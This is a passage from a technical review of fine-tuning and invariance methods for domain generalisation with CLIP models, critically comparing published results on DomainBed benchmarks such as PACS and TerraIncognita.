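Their averages for full fine-tuning and rank-2 LoRA given earlier, 67.1 and 74.7, came from a version of the same encoder trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion image-text pairs. On that version, a method called KAdaptation averaged 77.1. KAdaptation builds the update to a weight matrix from Kronecker products,

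$$\Delta W = \sum_i A_i \otimes (u_i v_i^\top),$$

where $A \otimes B$ means replacing each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole matrix $B$. All layers share the matrices $A_i$, which keeps the number of trained parameters at about 140,000. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so with the published settings a single term can have a rank of up to 64. LoRA's whole update had rank 2.

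The form and position of the update evidently matter as well as its size. Compacter, which also uses Kronecker products but places them in separate modules after the MLP layers, trained about 100,000 parameters but averaged only 70.0. Training the attention layers in full took 28.4 million parameters and gave 74.1.

Lee and colleagues also examined the shape of the loss around each trained model to look for an explanation. They computed the five largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, for models trained on PACS. A large eigenvalue means the loss curves sharply in some direction. The eigenvalues were closer to zero for KAdaptation and LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so the smaller updates led to flatter solutions.

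At best, flatness partly explains the accuracy figures. The KAdaptation models had much smaller eigenvalues than the LoRA models, but their accuracy on PACS was only 1.1 points higher (97.5 against 96.4). LoRA already scored 10.6 points above full fine-tuning (85.8), even though its eigenvalues were still widely spread. PACS is also too easy for CLIP to be a good dataset for testing explanations.

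### The camera-trap exception

Training more of the model helped more on TerraIncognita than on the other four datasets. With OpenAI's CLIP, accuracy on TerraIncognita was 40.6 per cent with a linear probe, 50.9 with trained biases in the attention layers, and 54.5 with trained biases in both kinds of layer. On the other four datasets, moving from the probe to the full set of biases added an average of only 2.5 points. With the LAION-2B model, training the attention layers in full beat LoRA by 5.3 points on TerraIncognita but did worse than LoRA on the other four.

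Lee and colleagues describe the probe as too heavily regularised for this dataset because its features can't change and aren't good enough as they are. This led them to design Mixture-of-Adapters, which offers several capacities at once. In every second transformer layer, they place four adapters with ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. A router projects each image patch's features into a small space, compares the result with a learned vector for each adapter by cosine similarity, and selects the best match. The model weights that adapter's output by the router's score and adds it to the output of the frozen layer. An extra loss term discourages the router from sending nearly all patches to one adapter.

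In pictures of the routing on TerraIncognita, patches showing an animal tend to go to the same adapter, even when the animal is in a different part of the frame. Background patches from the same camera also follow a stable pattern. These patterns don't establish that the router gives difficult patches more capacity. The ablations vary the type of router, the extra loss, the layers and the number of adapters, but not the mix of ranks, so four adapters of equal rank might have done just as well.

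The gains were also modest. Routing raised LoRA's average from 74.7 to 75.9 and KAdaptation's from 77.1 to 77.3, with more than ten times as many trained parameters in each case. On TerraIncognita, KAdaptation rose from 51.9 to 52.8, with a standard deviation of 1.4 between runs. Putting the adapters only in the last two eligible layers had a much larger effect there, cutting accuracy from 53.1 to 47.5. For unusual images, updating the earlier layers seems to matter more than routing between adapters.

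### Whether full fine-tuning had a fair trial

The results of 61.1 for full fine-tuning and 75.4 for bias tuning come from different experiments, so the gap between them is not decisive. Lee and colleagues took the first from the paper that introduced MIRO, a method for keeping features close to the pretrained ones, and measured the second themselves.

Their own comparison on the LAION-2B model has another problem, because a learning rate that suits 100,000 new parameters can be far too high for 86 million pretrained ones. They write that they kept hyperparameters fixed for each backbone, and they list a learning rate of 0.00005, although their supplement also mentions a DomainBed-style search.

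Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPood*, fully fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same five datasets with a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the earlier rate. They also initialised the classifier with CLIP's text vectors instead of random numbers. This was their baseline, trained with the ordinary ERM objective, and it averaged 76.7 per cent. Published averages for fully fine-tuning this model with the same kind of objective therefore differ by more than 15 points. Shu and colleagues did not test the learning rate and the classifier's initialisation separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Feature distortion would predict a substantial contribution from the initialisation.

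Full fine-tuning scored 76.7 and bias tuning 75.4, but this does not show that full fine-tuning is better. These experiments did not test bias tuning with a text-initialised head and a learning rate chosen to match, and it might gain from them too. However, the large advantage of freezing in the earlier comparison comes mostly from a weak baseline.

Training very few parameters can even reduce accuracy in cases where training many does not. In another of Shu and colleagues' tests, models were trained on half the classes of 11 datasets and tested on the other half. On the new classes, zero-shot CLIP scored 74.2 per cent, CoOp scored 63.2, and CLIPood, which trains the whole image encoder, scored 74.5. CoOp's prompt has few parameters, but it changes the text vector of every class at once. CLIPood leaves the text encoder frozen, though it also differs from plain ERM by adding a margin to the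 loss and averaging weights during training.

### Training a few thousand selected weights

Biases and low-rank updates restrict training to a fixed form, whatever the task. It is also possible to let the data determine which of the original weights to train. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, do this before training begins:

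1. Consider only the first linear layer of the MLP in each of the last few transformer blocks, and freeze everything else.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss at the pretrained weights, separately for a small sample from each training domain.
3. In each domain, mark the fraction $\rho$ of weights with the largest absolute gradients. Keep a weight only if it is marked in every domain.
4. Among these, drop the weights whose gradients vary between domains by more than the average amount.
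5. Train the remaining weights with the usual loss, without changing the selection.

The third step excludes weights that matter for only one domain, such as cartoons. The fourth excludes weights that training on one domain would increase and training on another would decrease. With eight blocks eligible, the method averaged 76.4 per cent on the five datasets, against 72.2 for the full fine-tuning baseline that Pan and colleagues list. It trained only about 1,500 weights in the image encoder for PACS, 4,700 for VLCS and 500 for OfficeHome.

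Pan and colleagues justify the sparsity with an upper bound on the loss in the test domain. It contains a term for each training domain of the form

$$\frac{\beta^2}{\left(C_{\min} + 2(1-\rho)\right)n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\beta$ is a constant describing how smooth and stable the learning problem is, and $C_{\min}$ is the smallest absolute gradient in that domain. A smaller $\rho$ makes the term smaller. But between $\rho = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0001$, the expression $2(1-\rho)$ only rises from 1.8 to almost 2, so sparsity itself barely changes the bound in the range where Pan and colleagues use it. The bound also includes the divergence between training and test domains, which nobody can measure in advance.

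The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Accuracy on OfficeHome rose to 84.5 per cent as $\rho$ fell to 0.0001, then declined slightly at 0.00001. Sparsity also improved accuracy when Pan and colleagues chose weights by their total gradient and ignored differences between domains, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on the selection rule. However, their search covered eight values of $\rho$, two learning rates, five dropout rates and three sample sizes for each dataset, and the 72.2 baseline probably didn't have an equally extensive search.

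The table collects the results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, in per cent, so that the same pretrained model underlies every row.

| What was trained | Source | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (zero-shot) | Shu and colleagues | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 | 57.5 | 70.2 |
| Linear probe | Lee and colleagues | 95.5 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 40.6 | 55.7 | 70.7 |
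| All biases | Lee and colleagues | 96.1 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 54.5 | 59.6 | 75.4 |
| Selected weights | Pan and colleagues | 96.0 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 76.4 |
| Everything | quoted by Lee and colleagues | 83.4 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Everything | listed by Pan and colleagues | 93.7 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| Everything | Shu and colleagues | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 76.7 |

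Without TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset, training all biases averages 80.6, training selected weights 80.7, and Shu and colleagues' full fine-tuning 80.6. Zero-shot CLIP averages 79.4 on the same four datasets. So with competent training, the number of trained parameters made almost no difference on these four, and no method improved much on the original model. The three methods differ almost entirely on TerraIncognita, where full fine-tuning did best.

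### Comparisons in which freezing gave no advantage

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) reported an even less favourable result for the linear probe in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images, trained it on one DomainNet domain at a time, and tested it on the others. Averaged over the six training domains, full fine-tuning scored highest, at 73 per cent, and the probe lowest, at 61. Five parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA, bias tuning and adapters, scored close to one another while training between 0.07 and about 2 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

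This study used a learning rate chosen separately for each method. Compared with the best rate for full fine-tuning, the best rate for most training domains was ten times as high for the probe and two and a half to five times as high for LoRA. This is further reason to distrust comparisons that use a single rate for all methods.

The scores call for caution because they are the highest reached during training, so the stopping point depended on test-domain accuracy. They are also surprisingly high. CLIP models trained on five DomainNet domains usually get about 60 per cent on the sixth, so 73 per cent from a weaker pretrained model and a single training domain is hard to accept as ordinary accuracy on the same task. The ranking of the methods is probably more useful than the scores themselves.

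The probe's low score is compatible with the theory of feature distortion, because Kumar and colleagues predict an advantage for frozen features only if those features are good for the shifted data. ImageNet-21k consists mostly of photographs, so a model pretrained on it has learned much less about sketches and quick drawings than CLIP has. The earlier PACS results with ImageNet networks followed the same pattern, with the probe far behind full fine-tuning on sketches and slightly ahead on photographs.

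Li and colleagues also attacked their models by changing pixels by at most 1/255, using an algorithm that refined the changes over 15 steps to raise the loss. More training often reduced accuracy under attack. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, it rose to about 25 per cent in the first 400 steps and then fell to about 10, while ordinary accuracy climbed to around 90. They scored each method on the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack that it reached during training. Bias tuning had the best score on the two simplest datasets and Compacter on the three harder ones. Full fine-tuning was usually below average, but on Caltech-256 it scored 0.26, ahead of LoRA at 0.23 and adapters at 0.21. A capacity that works well on new domains may therefore work poorly against attacks.

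Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test on language models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, evaluating over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Except in the zero-shot tests, they first adapted the models to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They then tested the models on 15 other datasets, with sources such as Amazon reviews, news stories and medical articles. The parameter-efficient methods were LoRA, two kinds of adapter and prefix tuning, which is similar to prompt tuning but adds learned vectors inside the network.

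Awadalla and colleagues did not simply compare scores on the 15 shifted datasets. A model that is better at SQuAD is usually better elsewhere too, so they measured effective robustness:

$$\rho_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{out}} - \beta(S_{\text{in}}).$$

$S_{\text{in}}$ is the model's score on SQuAD, $S_{\text{out}}$ is its average score on the other datasets, and $\beta$ is the trend that fully fine-tuned models follow. A positive value means the model loses less under the shift than a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score. By this measure, the parameter-efficient methods were not noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning.

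Models that received no gradient updates, whether zero-shot or given solved examples in their input, were more robust than the trend. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. Robustness seems to have depended more on how far training had specialised the model to SQuAD than on how many parameters it had changed.

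This does not directly contradict the DomainBed results, which report only accuracy on the shifted data. A method that improves accuracy on familiar and shifted data together would score higher on DomainBed but have no effective robustness. For example, in Shu and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet with 16 images per class, CoOp averaged 59.3 per cent on four shifted test sets, compared with 57.6 for full fine-tuning. But CoOp was also ahead on ImageNet itself, at 71.5 against 68.2, so part of its lead on the shifted sets may just reflect a better fit to the task.

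### A rule for choosing capacity

Training more of the model may help when the task is far from the pretraining data, because the frozen features may lack something that only training can add. But changing the features is more likely to do damage when the test data are far from the fine-tuning data. There is more reason to train on camera-trap photographs, which are unusual on the web, because photographs from other camera traps can still teach a model something about them. There is less reason to change the features when fine-tuning CLIP on sketches and testing it on photographs, because pretraining already covered photographs thoroughly and the sketches add little.

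A sensible rule is to start with the smallest update and add capacity only while it improves accuracy on a held-out training domain. The steps could be zero-shot classification, a linear probe, bias-only tuning or low-rank LoRA, and full fine-tuning from a text-initialised or probe-trained head. Each step needs its own learning-rate search.

On PACS, the table shows 96.2 for zero-shot, 95.5 for the probe, 96.1 for training the biases and 96.1 for well-tuned full fine-tuning, so there is no reason to train more than a prompt, and perhaps no reason to train anything. On TerraIncognita the same methods score 33.4, 40.6, 54.5 and 60.9, so stopping at the probe would lose about 20 points compared with full fine-tuning. A low zero-shot score alone doesn't justify training the whole network. If the probe does much better on the held-out domain, CLIP's features were probably adequate and the zero-shot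 score was low because the class names worked poorly as prompts.

With only a few labelled images per class, held-out scores will be noisy, so a small update is safer unless a larger one scores clearly higher. The evidence for full fine-tuning is also weaker than the evidence for training more than a probe. Among the CLIP results, support for full fine-tuning comes mostly from TerraIncognita and from a 6.4-point difference between two research groups' experiments.

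## Adding penalties that enforce invariance across domains

Invariance penalties use the domain labels that ERM ignores, in the hope that patterns shared by photographs, paintings and cartoons will also hold for sketches. The best of them gained only about a point over ERM in DomainBed, and CORAL's penalty has no effect on a text prompt. Whether a penalty can still work with a given module depends on what it measures.

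### Four penalties

In the formulas below, $R_e$ is the model's average loss in training domain $e$, and $z$ is the feature vector of an image.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every domain. Checking this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each domain at every training step. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities) by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing $w$ would lower the loss in any domain:

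$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \left.\frac{\partial R_e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ maps an image to its logits and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A negative derivative means more confident predictions would lower the loss in that domain, and a positive one means less confident predictions would.

V-REx, from Krueger and colleagues, compares the losses themselves:

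$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

A model can lower this variance by improving in its worst domain or by getting worse in its best one. The second is a risk when one domain is harder for reasons that no model can fix. Ding, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization*, list wrong labels and images of several objects among the causes of conflict between training domains. They also plotted ERM's losses on TerraIncognita and found that, from the middle of training, the loss in one location tended to fall as the loss in another rose.

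CORAL ignores the losses and compares the mean $\mu_e$ and covariance matrix $C_e$ of the features in each pair of domains:

$$\min \sum_e R_e + \lambda \sum_{e<e'} \left( \lVert \mu_e - \mu_{e'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_e - C_{e'} \rVert_F^2 \right)$$

Domain-adversarial training, often called DANN after the networks that Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, replaces these fixed statistics with a second classifier $d$, which tries to name the domain from the features. The encoder $f$, which produces $z$, and the ordinary classifier $c$ train against it:

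$$\min_{f,\,c}\ \max_{d}\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,\ell(c(z), y) - \lambda\,\ell(d(z), e)\,\big]$$

The classifier $d$ lowers its own loss while the encoder raises it, until the features no longer reveal the domain.

The CORAL and DANN penalties don't use class labels, so they can discourage useful features when the mix of classes varies across domains. If one camera trap photographs mostly coyotes and another mostly rabbits, features that identify the animal perfectly will have different means at the two cameras, and both methods will penalise them.

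### An IRMv1 example

Take two equally common classes and a model that uses a single feature with two values. The model gives a logit of $a$ to the class that the feature indicates and $-a$ to the other value, so its confidence is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. If the feature agrees with the label in a fraction $p_e$ of cases, then

$$R_e = \ln(1+e^{-a}) + (1-p_e)\,a, \qquad \left.\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} = a\,\big(\sigma(a) - p_e\big).$$

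One candidate feature is spurious and agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain and 80% in the second. The other is invariant and agrees 75% of the time in both. ERM sets each feature's confidence to its average agreement, 85% for the spurious feature and 75% for the invariant one.

| | Spurious feature | Invariant feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit $a$ | 1.735 | 1.099 |
| Loss in the two domains | 0.336 and 0.509 | 0.562 and 0.562 |
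| Summed loss | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| Derivatives | −0.087 and +0.087 | 0 and 0 |
| Summed squared penalty | 0.015 | 0 |

ERM selects the spurious feature because its summed loss is lower by 0.279. At these logits, IRMv1 selects the invariant feature only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.279/0.015, or about 19. If training can also adjust the spurious feature's logit, the threshold rises slightly, to about 19.5.

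A real model can also combine the two features, and then a larger penalty weight $\lambda$ reduces its reliance on the spurious one, but no finite value eliminates it. The penalty is a sum of squares that are all zero at the purely invariant solution, so its gradient is zero there. If the two features make errors independently, relying slightly on the spurious one lowers the ordinary loss by more than it raises the penalty.

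V-REx also detects the difference. The spurious feature's losses have a variance of 0.0075, so $\beta$ must exceed about 37. CORAL and DANN detect nothing, because the spurious feature has the same distribution in both domains, taking each value half the time, and only its relation to the label changes. These two penalties are therefore better suited to changes of style than to spurious correlations of this kind.

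IRMv1 and V-REx have little effect once the model fits every training example with high confidence, because the losses and the derivatives are then close to zero in every domain, whichever features the model uses. A prompt with 8,192 numbers probably can't fit the training data as closely as 86 million weights can, so these penalties may stay active longer with prompt tuning than with full fine-tuning.

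### What each module lets a penalty change

In CLIP, the logit for class $i$ is $s_i = \cos(w_i, f)/\tau$, where $f$ is now the image vector and $w_i$ is the text vector. A text prompt changes $w_i$ but not $f$.

| Penalty | Quantity it works on | Text prompt | Adapter after the image encoder | Visual prompt or LoRA in the image encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | Derivative of each domain's loss | Can change it | Can change it | Can change it |
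| V-REx | Each domain's loss | Can change it | Can change it | Can change it |
| CORAL | Mean and covariance of image features | Cannot | Only in the adapter's output | Can change it |
| DANN | Domain information in image features | Cannot | Only in the adapter's output | Can change it |

For IRMv1, the derivative in CLIP is

$$\left.\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\sum_i p_i s_i - s_y\Big],$$

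where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. Multiplying every logit by $w$ has the same effect as changing CLIP's temperature, so the penalty is high when some domain would do better with a different temperature. It depends on the text vectors, so gradients reach the prompt. A prompt also doesn't need to remove the background from the image features to stop using it. It can move the text vectors until the background no longer favours one class over another.

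When DANN is used with a text prompt, the prompt receives no gradient from the domain classifier because the image features are frozen. The classifier still learns from those features, so its loss changes during training, which can make the method appear to work. Computing the gradient of the penalty alone, with respect to the trained parameters, reveals the problem in one step. One could instead align the logits, which a text prompt does change. LoRA in the text encoder has the same limits as a text prompt, since it also leaves the image vectors unchanged.

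### Domain-adversarial training of the whole encoder

Son and colleagues tested DANN on CLIP by fine-tuning the full model on ImageNet and measuring accuracy on their 33 test sets. ImageNet has no separate domains, so they seem to have used synthetic images in many styles as the domains. Starting from the CLIP model that had unlearned DomainNet, DANN averaged 42.5 per cent, compared with 43.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. When the captioned images from the unlearning experiment were added to the training data, DANN averaged 47.5 and ordinary fine-tuning 49.0. They conclude that invariance across the whole encoder is harmful because the model forgets useful features from pretraining.

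The scores for individual datasets support a weaker conclusion. In the first comparison, DANN scored 32.5 per cent on PACS sketches, against 71.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. This one dataset accounts for the entire difference in the averages, since the two methods tie at about 43 per cent over the other 32 datasets. With CLIP's original weights, averaging the published scores gives 46.2 for DANN and 47.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. DANN did better on 15 datasets and worse on 17, and PACS sketches again account for most of its deficit.

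Forgetting should also show up on tasks that require fine distinctions, such as telling apart pet breeds, flowers, cars, dishes and aircraft. With the original weights, DANN scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on all five datasets, but after unlearning it scored slightly lower on all five. So DANN didn't help, and it did badly on sketches, where invariance to style should have been most useful, but there is little evidence that it broadly damages CLIP.

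### Invariance only at the classifier

CLIP-DCA, Son and colleagues' own method, lets the encoder keep information about domains and tries to keep that information out of the classification. It first needs a supply of styles:

1. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists 512 styles, such as pixel art.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 produces eight pictures in each style, with no class named in the prompt, for 4,096 pictures in total.
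3. LLaVA looks at the pictures and writes a description of each style.

CLIP's image encoder ends in a linear layer that produces the vector for classification, which Son and colleagues call the class head. They add a second linear layer beside it, the domain head, and discard it after training. The loss has six terms. Two of them apply to ImageNet pictures:

- $C_1$ matches the class head's output to the text vector of the class name, as ordinary fine-tuning does.
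- $C_2$ penalises correlation between the outputs of the class head and the domain head.

The other four apply to the synthetic pictures:

- $C_3$ is the same penalty as $C_2$.
- $C_4$ penalises correlation between the class head's output and the text vector of the style description.
- $C_5$ matches the domain head's output to that text vector.
- $C_6$ matches the text vector to LLaVA's internal representation of the description, so that the text encoder learns about styles too.

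For a batch of $n$ images, the correlation penalty between outputs $u$ and $v$ is

$$\ell_d(u,v) = \sum_j \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \hat u_{bj}\, \hat v_{bj} \Big)^2,$$

where the hats mean that each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the batch. Son and colleagues describe this as enforcing statistical independence, but it is much weaker than that. It compares only matching coordinates, so the class head could copy the domain head's first coordinate into its own second coordinate without necessarily raising the penalty. Their pseudocode differs from this description and penalises the inner product of the two vectors for each image, which leaves similar gaps.

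The ablations, again starting from the unlearned CLIP and including the captioned images, give these averages over the 33 datasets:

| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 49.0 |
| Style descriptions for the domain head | 49.1 |
| Style descriptions and LLaVA's representations | 49.0 |
| Style descriptions and the correlation penalty | 50.8 |
| All three | 52.1 |

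Teaching CLIP about styles therefore had no effect without the correlation penalty, but may have helped with it. The full method's 3.1-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because Son and colleagues compared more than a dozen settings of the loss weights by their average accuracy on the 33 test sets. Those averages ranged from 49.0 to 52.1, so the worst setting only matched ordinary fine-tuning. The rival methods ran with default settings. Without the captioned images, CLIP-DCA had a larger lead, at 48.6 against 43.6.

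CLIP-DCA trains the whole model. Its losses don't require this, and the same two heads could be attached to an encoder trained with LoRA, but the experiments don't test whether the penalty would still help in that case.

### Visual prompts that hide the domain

Researchers can also seek invariance while keeping CLIP's weights frozen. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with two sets of text prompts and two sets of visual prompts.

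The method starts with text because features shared across domains are easier to separate from domain-specific ones there. GPT-3 describes what each class looks like in each domain, then summarises what the descriptions of a class have in common. For a horse, the summary keeps the shape and body parts but omits colour and background. One set of text prompts learns to classify images while staying close to these summaries. A second set learns to identify domains and produces a text vector $h_m$ for each training domain $m$.

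Cheng and colleagues then freeze the text prompts and train visual prompts inside the image encoder. The prompts for the domain-invariant image vector $z^I$ have the usual classification loss, a term that keeps $z^I$ near CLIP's original image vector, and a domain confusion loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mix} = -\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{m=1}^{N_s} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(z^I, h_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N_s} \exp(\cos(z^I, h_k)/\tau)}$$

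This penalty is lowest when the image vector is equally similar to all $N_s$ domain vectors. It resembles DANN but is easier to optimise, since the domain vectors stay fixed and no second classifier trains against the encoder. It is also easier to satisfy, because with three training domains, equal similarity imposes only two linear conditions on a vector with hundreds of coordinates. A newly trained domain classifier might therefore still recognise the domain from the remaining information in the vector.

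A second stage, new in the 2025 version, simulates unfamiliar styles. It replaces the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer's output with a mixture of those from other images in the batch. It uses a few gradient steps to find the mixture that raises the classification loss most while keeping the final features close to the original ones. The visual prompts then train on both the original and the restyled features.

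The 2024 version, which lacks this stage, averaged 77.8 per cent on DomainBed's five photographic and artistic datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16, according to a table in Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*. In the same table, a linear probe scored 75.7 and CLIPood, which has no invariance penalty, scored 78.6. The prompts are therefore competitive, but the score reflects the language descriptions and a domain-specific predictor as well as the confusion loss, so it isn't evidence that hiding the domain helped.

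### Orthogonal low-rank updates

Ding and colleagues group another method, PEGO, with those that learn domain-invariant knowledge. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn to Preserve and Diversify*, attach $N$ LoRA modules to each of two attention matrices in every layer of CLIP's image encoder and add two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{preserve} = \sum_{i} \lVert W^\top B_i A_i \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{diversify} = \sum_{i<j} \lVert (B_i A_i)^\top B_j A_j \rVert_1$$

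PEGO's first penalty pushes each update to change the layer's output in directions orthogonal to those the pretrained matrix $W$ produces. The second pushes the updates to use different directions from one another. Neither penalty uses domain labels or compares domains, so PEGO is a way of regularising LoRA. Any invariance it gives comes from preserving the invariance CLIP already has.

The first penalty can't work quite as described. In this encoder $W$ is a 768 by 768 matrix, and a trained matrix of that kind is almost always invertible. If $W$ is invertible, $W^\top BA$ is zero only when $BA$ is zero. In practice the penalty must shrink the update and steer it towards directions in which $W$ produces little output. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the main components of the update were nearly orthogonal to the ten largest components of $W$.

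Across the five datasets, PEGO averaged 76.1 per cent and ordinary rank-4 LoRA 75.0. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, from 54.8 to 57.3. But several LoRA modules have more parameters than one, so this isn't yet the added gain of the penalties. The ablation makes the fairer comparison, with the same group of modules throughout:

| Penalties | PACS (%) | OfficeHome (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 95.3 | 82.9 |
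| Preserve only | 96.1 | 83.0 |
| Diversify only | 96.4 | 83.8 |
| Both | 96.6 | 84.2 |
| A single LoRA module, no penalty | 96.0 | 83.4 |

The penalties add 1.2 points on PACS and 1.4 on OfficeHome. About half of that gain only offsets the loss from using extra modules, because a group of modules without penalties did worse than a single module. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, PEGO and LoRA were level on PACS and VLCS, but PEGO led by 4.5 points on TerraIncognita. This is decent evidence for a small improvement on easy datasets and perhaps a larger one on unusual images.

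### Pulling each class towards a fixed text vector

Lyou and colleagues argue that CLIP's image features are a poor guide to invariance. They measured how much information different encoders' vectors hold about the class and the domain of PACS images. Vectors from image encoders held a lot of information about both, while vectors from text encoders applied to captions of the same images held almost none about the domain, even though the captions often named the style.

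Their method therefore uses only text vectors as a guide. It aims to keep what the features $Z$ reveal about the label $Y$ and to discard what else they reveal about the image $X$:

$$\min\ -I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X \mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. Maximising the first term amounts to the usual CLIP classification loss, with the text vector $t_k$ of "a photo of a [class]" frozen. The second term is intractable, so Lyou and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, which is small when images of class $k$ have vectors close to $t_k$. For unit vectors, the bound comes down to minimising

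$$-t_k^\top \bar z_k = -\lVert \bar z_k \rVert \cos(t_k, \bar z_k),$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the mean image vector of the class in the current batch. They found the product hard to optimise and split it into two losses, one rewarding the length of $\bar z_k$ and the other its alignment with $t_k$. The length measures how tightly a class clusters. Two identical unit vectors have a mean of length 1, while two at an angle of 60 degrees have a mean of length 0.87.

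This method also uses no domain labels. A sketch and a photograph of a house lose their differences because both move towards the same point. Having a different mix of classes in each domain does no harm, unlike in CORAL and DANN, because the compression happens within each class.

The reported gains are far larger than any others in this area. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the method averaged 86.3 per cent on the five datasets, compared with 79.2 for the best competing method. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, the averages were 75.4 and 68.3. The method trains the whole image encoder and a small transformer on top, so these aren't results for prompts or LoRA. But the ablation trains the same parameters with and without the two losses. For CLIP, adding them raised accuracy from 85.2 to 93.2 on OfficeHome, from 96.8 to 98.5 on PACS and from 60.3 to 75.8 on DomainNet.

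The method's results give reason to wait for an independent replication. On four of the five datasets, it beats the CLIP model that Teterwak and colleagues trained on data that included the test domain. The training set-ups differ, so that model's accuracy isn't a strict upper limit, but the margin on OfficeHome, 93.2 against 86.2, is surprisingly large.

The DomainNet ablation is also hard to explain. DomainNet has 345 classes and the batch size is 64. Assuming classes are equally common, about 60 per cent of the classes in a batch would appear only once if the batch has 64 images per domain, and about 90 per cent if it has 64 in total. The length loss would have no effect on those classes, because the mean of one unit vector always has length 1. Yet adding that loss alone raised CLIP's accuracy on DomainNet by 14.9 points, more than on either of the other two datasets.

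The choice of text vectors mattered less than the theory suggests, at least with few classes. On OfficeHome with a ResNet-50, classification loss alone with CLIP's text vectors gave 73.4 per cent. The full method gave 79.0 per cent with CLIP's text vectors and 76.6 with random fixed vectors, so most of the gain on OfficeHome seems to come from pulling each class towards any fixed point. On DomainNet, random vectors did much worse than CLIP's, with 36.4 per cent against 58.3.

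Lyou and colleagues also tested four existing methods on backbones (pretrained image networks) not previously used with them. MIRO keeps features close to the pretrained ones, CLIPood is the method from Shu and colleagues, and RISE and VL2V transfer CLIP's image and text knowledge into another network. The table gives each method's average lead over a linear probe, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita.

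| Backbone | Linear probe (%) | MIRO | CLIPood | RISE | VL2V | Text-anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet | 65.4 | +3.7 | +5.9 | +5.2 | +7.1 | +9.3 |
| DeiT | 74.1 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +2.5 | +11.9 |
| RegNetY, pretrained on Instagram images | 77.5 | +1.7 | +3.8 | +2.5 | +3.7 | +10.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 78.5 | +0.7 | −7.4 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +11.0 |
| DINOv2 | 80.1 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −10.4 | +1.3 | +4.8 |

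The four rivals lead clearly on the weakest backbone, but on the two strongest their leads mostly shrink to about a point or turn negative. The trend has an exception, since all four do better on RegNetY than on the weaker DeiT. Tuning may explain some of the worst results, because Lyou and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate when moving a method to a new backbone, and CLIPood was designed for CLIP. None of the four is a classical invariance penalty. Even so, a robust method that beat ERM on an older network may add nothing to a linear probe on a better one.

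Discarding everything except the class has drawbacks. On OfficeHome, the text-anchored method was right on 13.4 per cent of images that VL2V got wrong, but wrong on 7.1 per cent that VL2V got right. Many of these errors involved ambiguous objects that the surroundings would have helped to identify, such as an oven labelled as a printer. The benefit also nearly disappears on classes left out of training, where the method scored 78.8 per cent, compared with 78.2 for CLIPood and 77.6 for zero-shot CLIP.

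## Training separate prompts or adapters for each domain

Invariance penalties try to remove the differences between domains. Another classical approach keeps the differences and gives each training domain some parameters of its own:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{shared}} + \Delta_d$$

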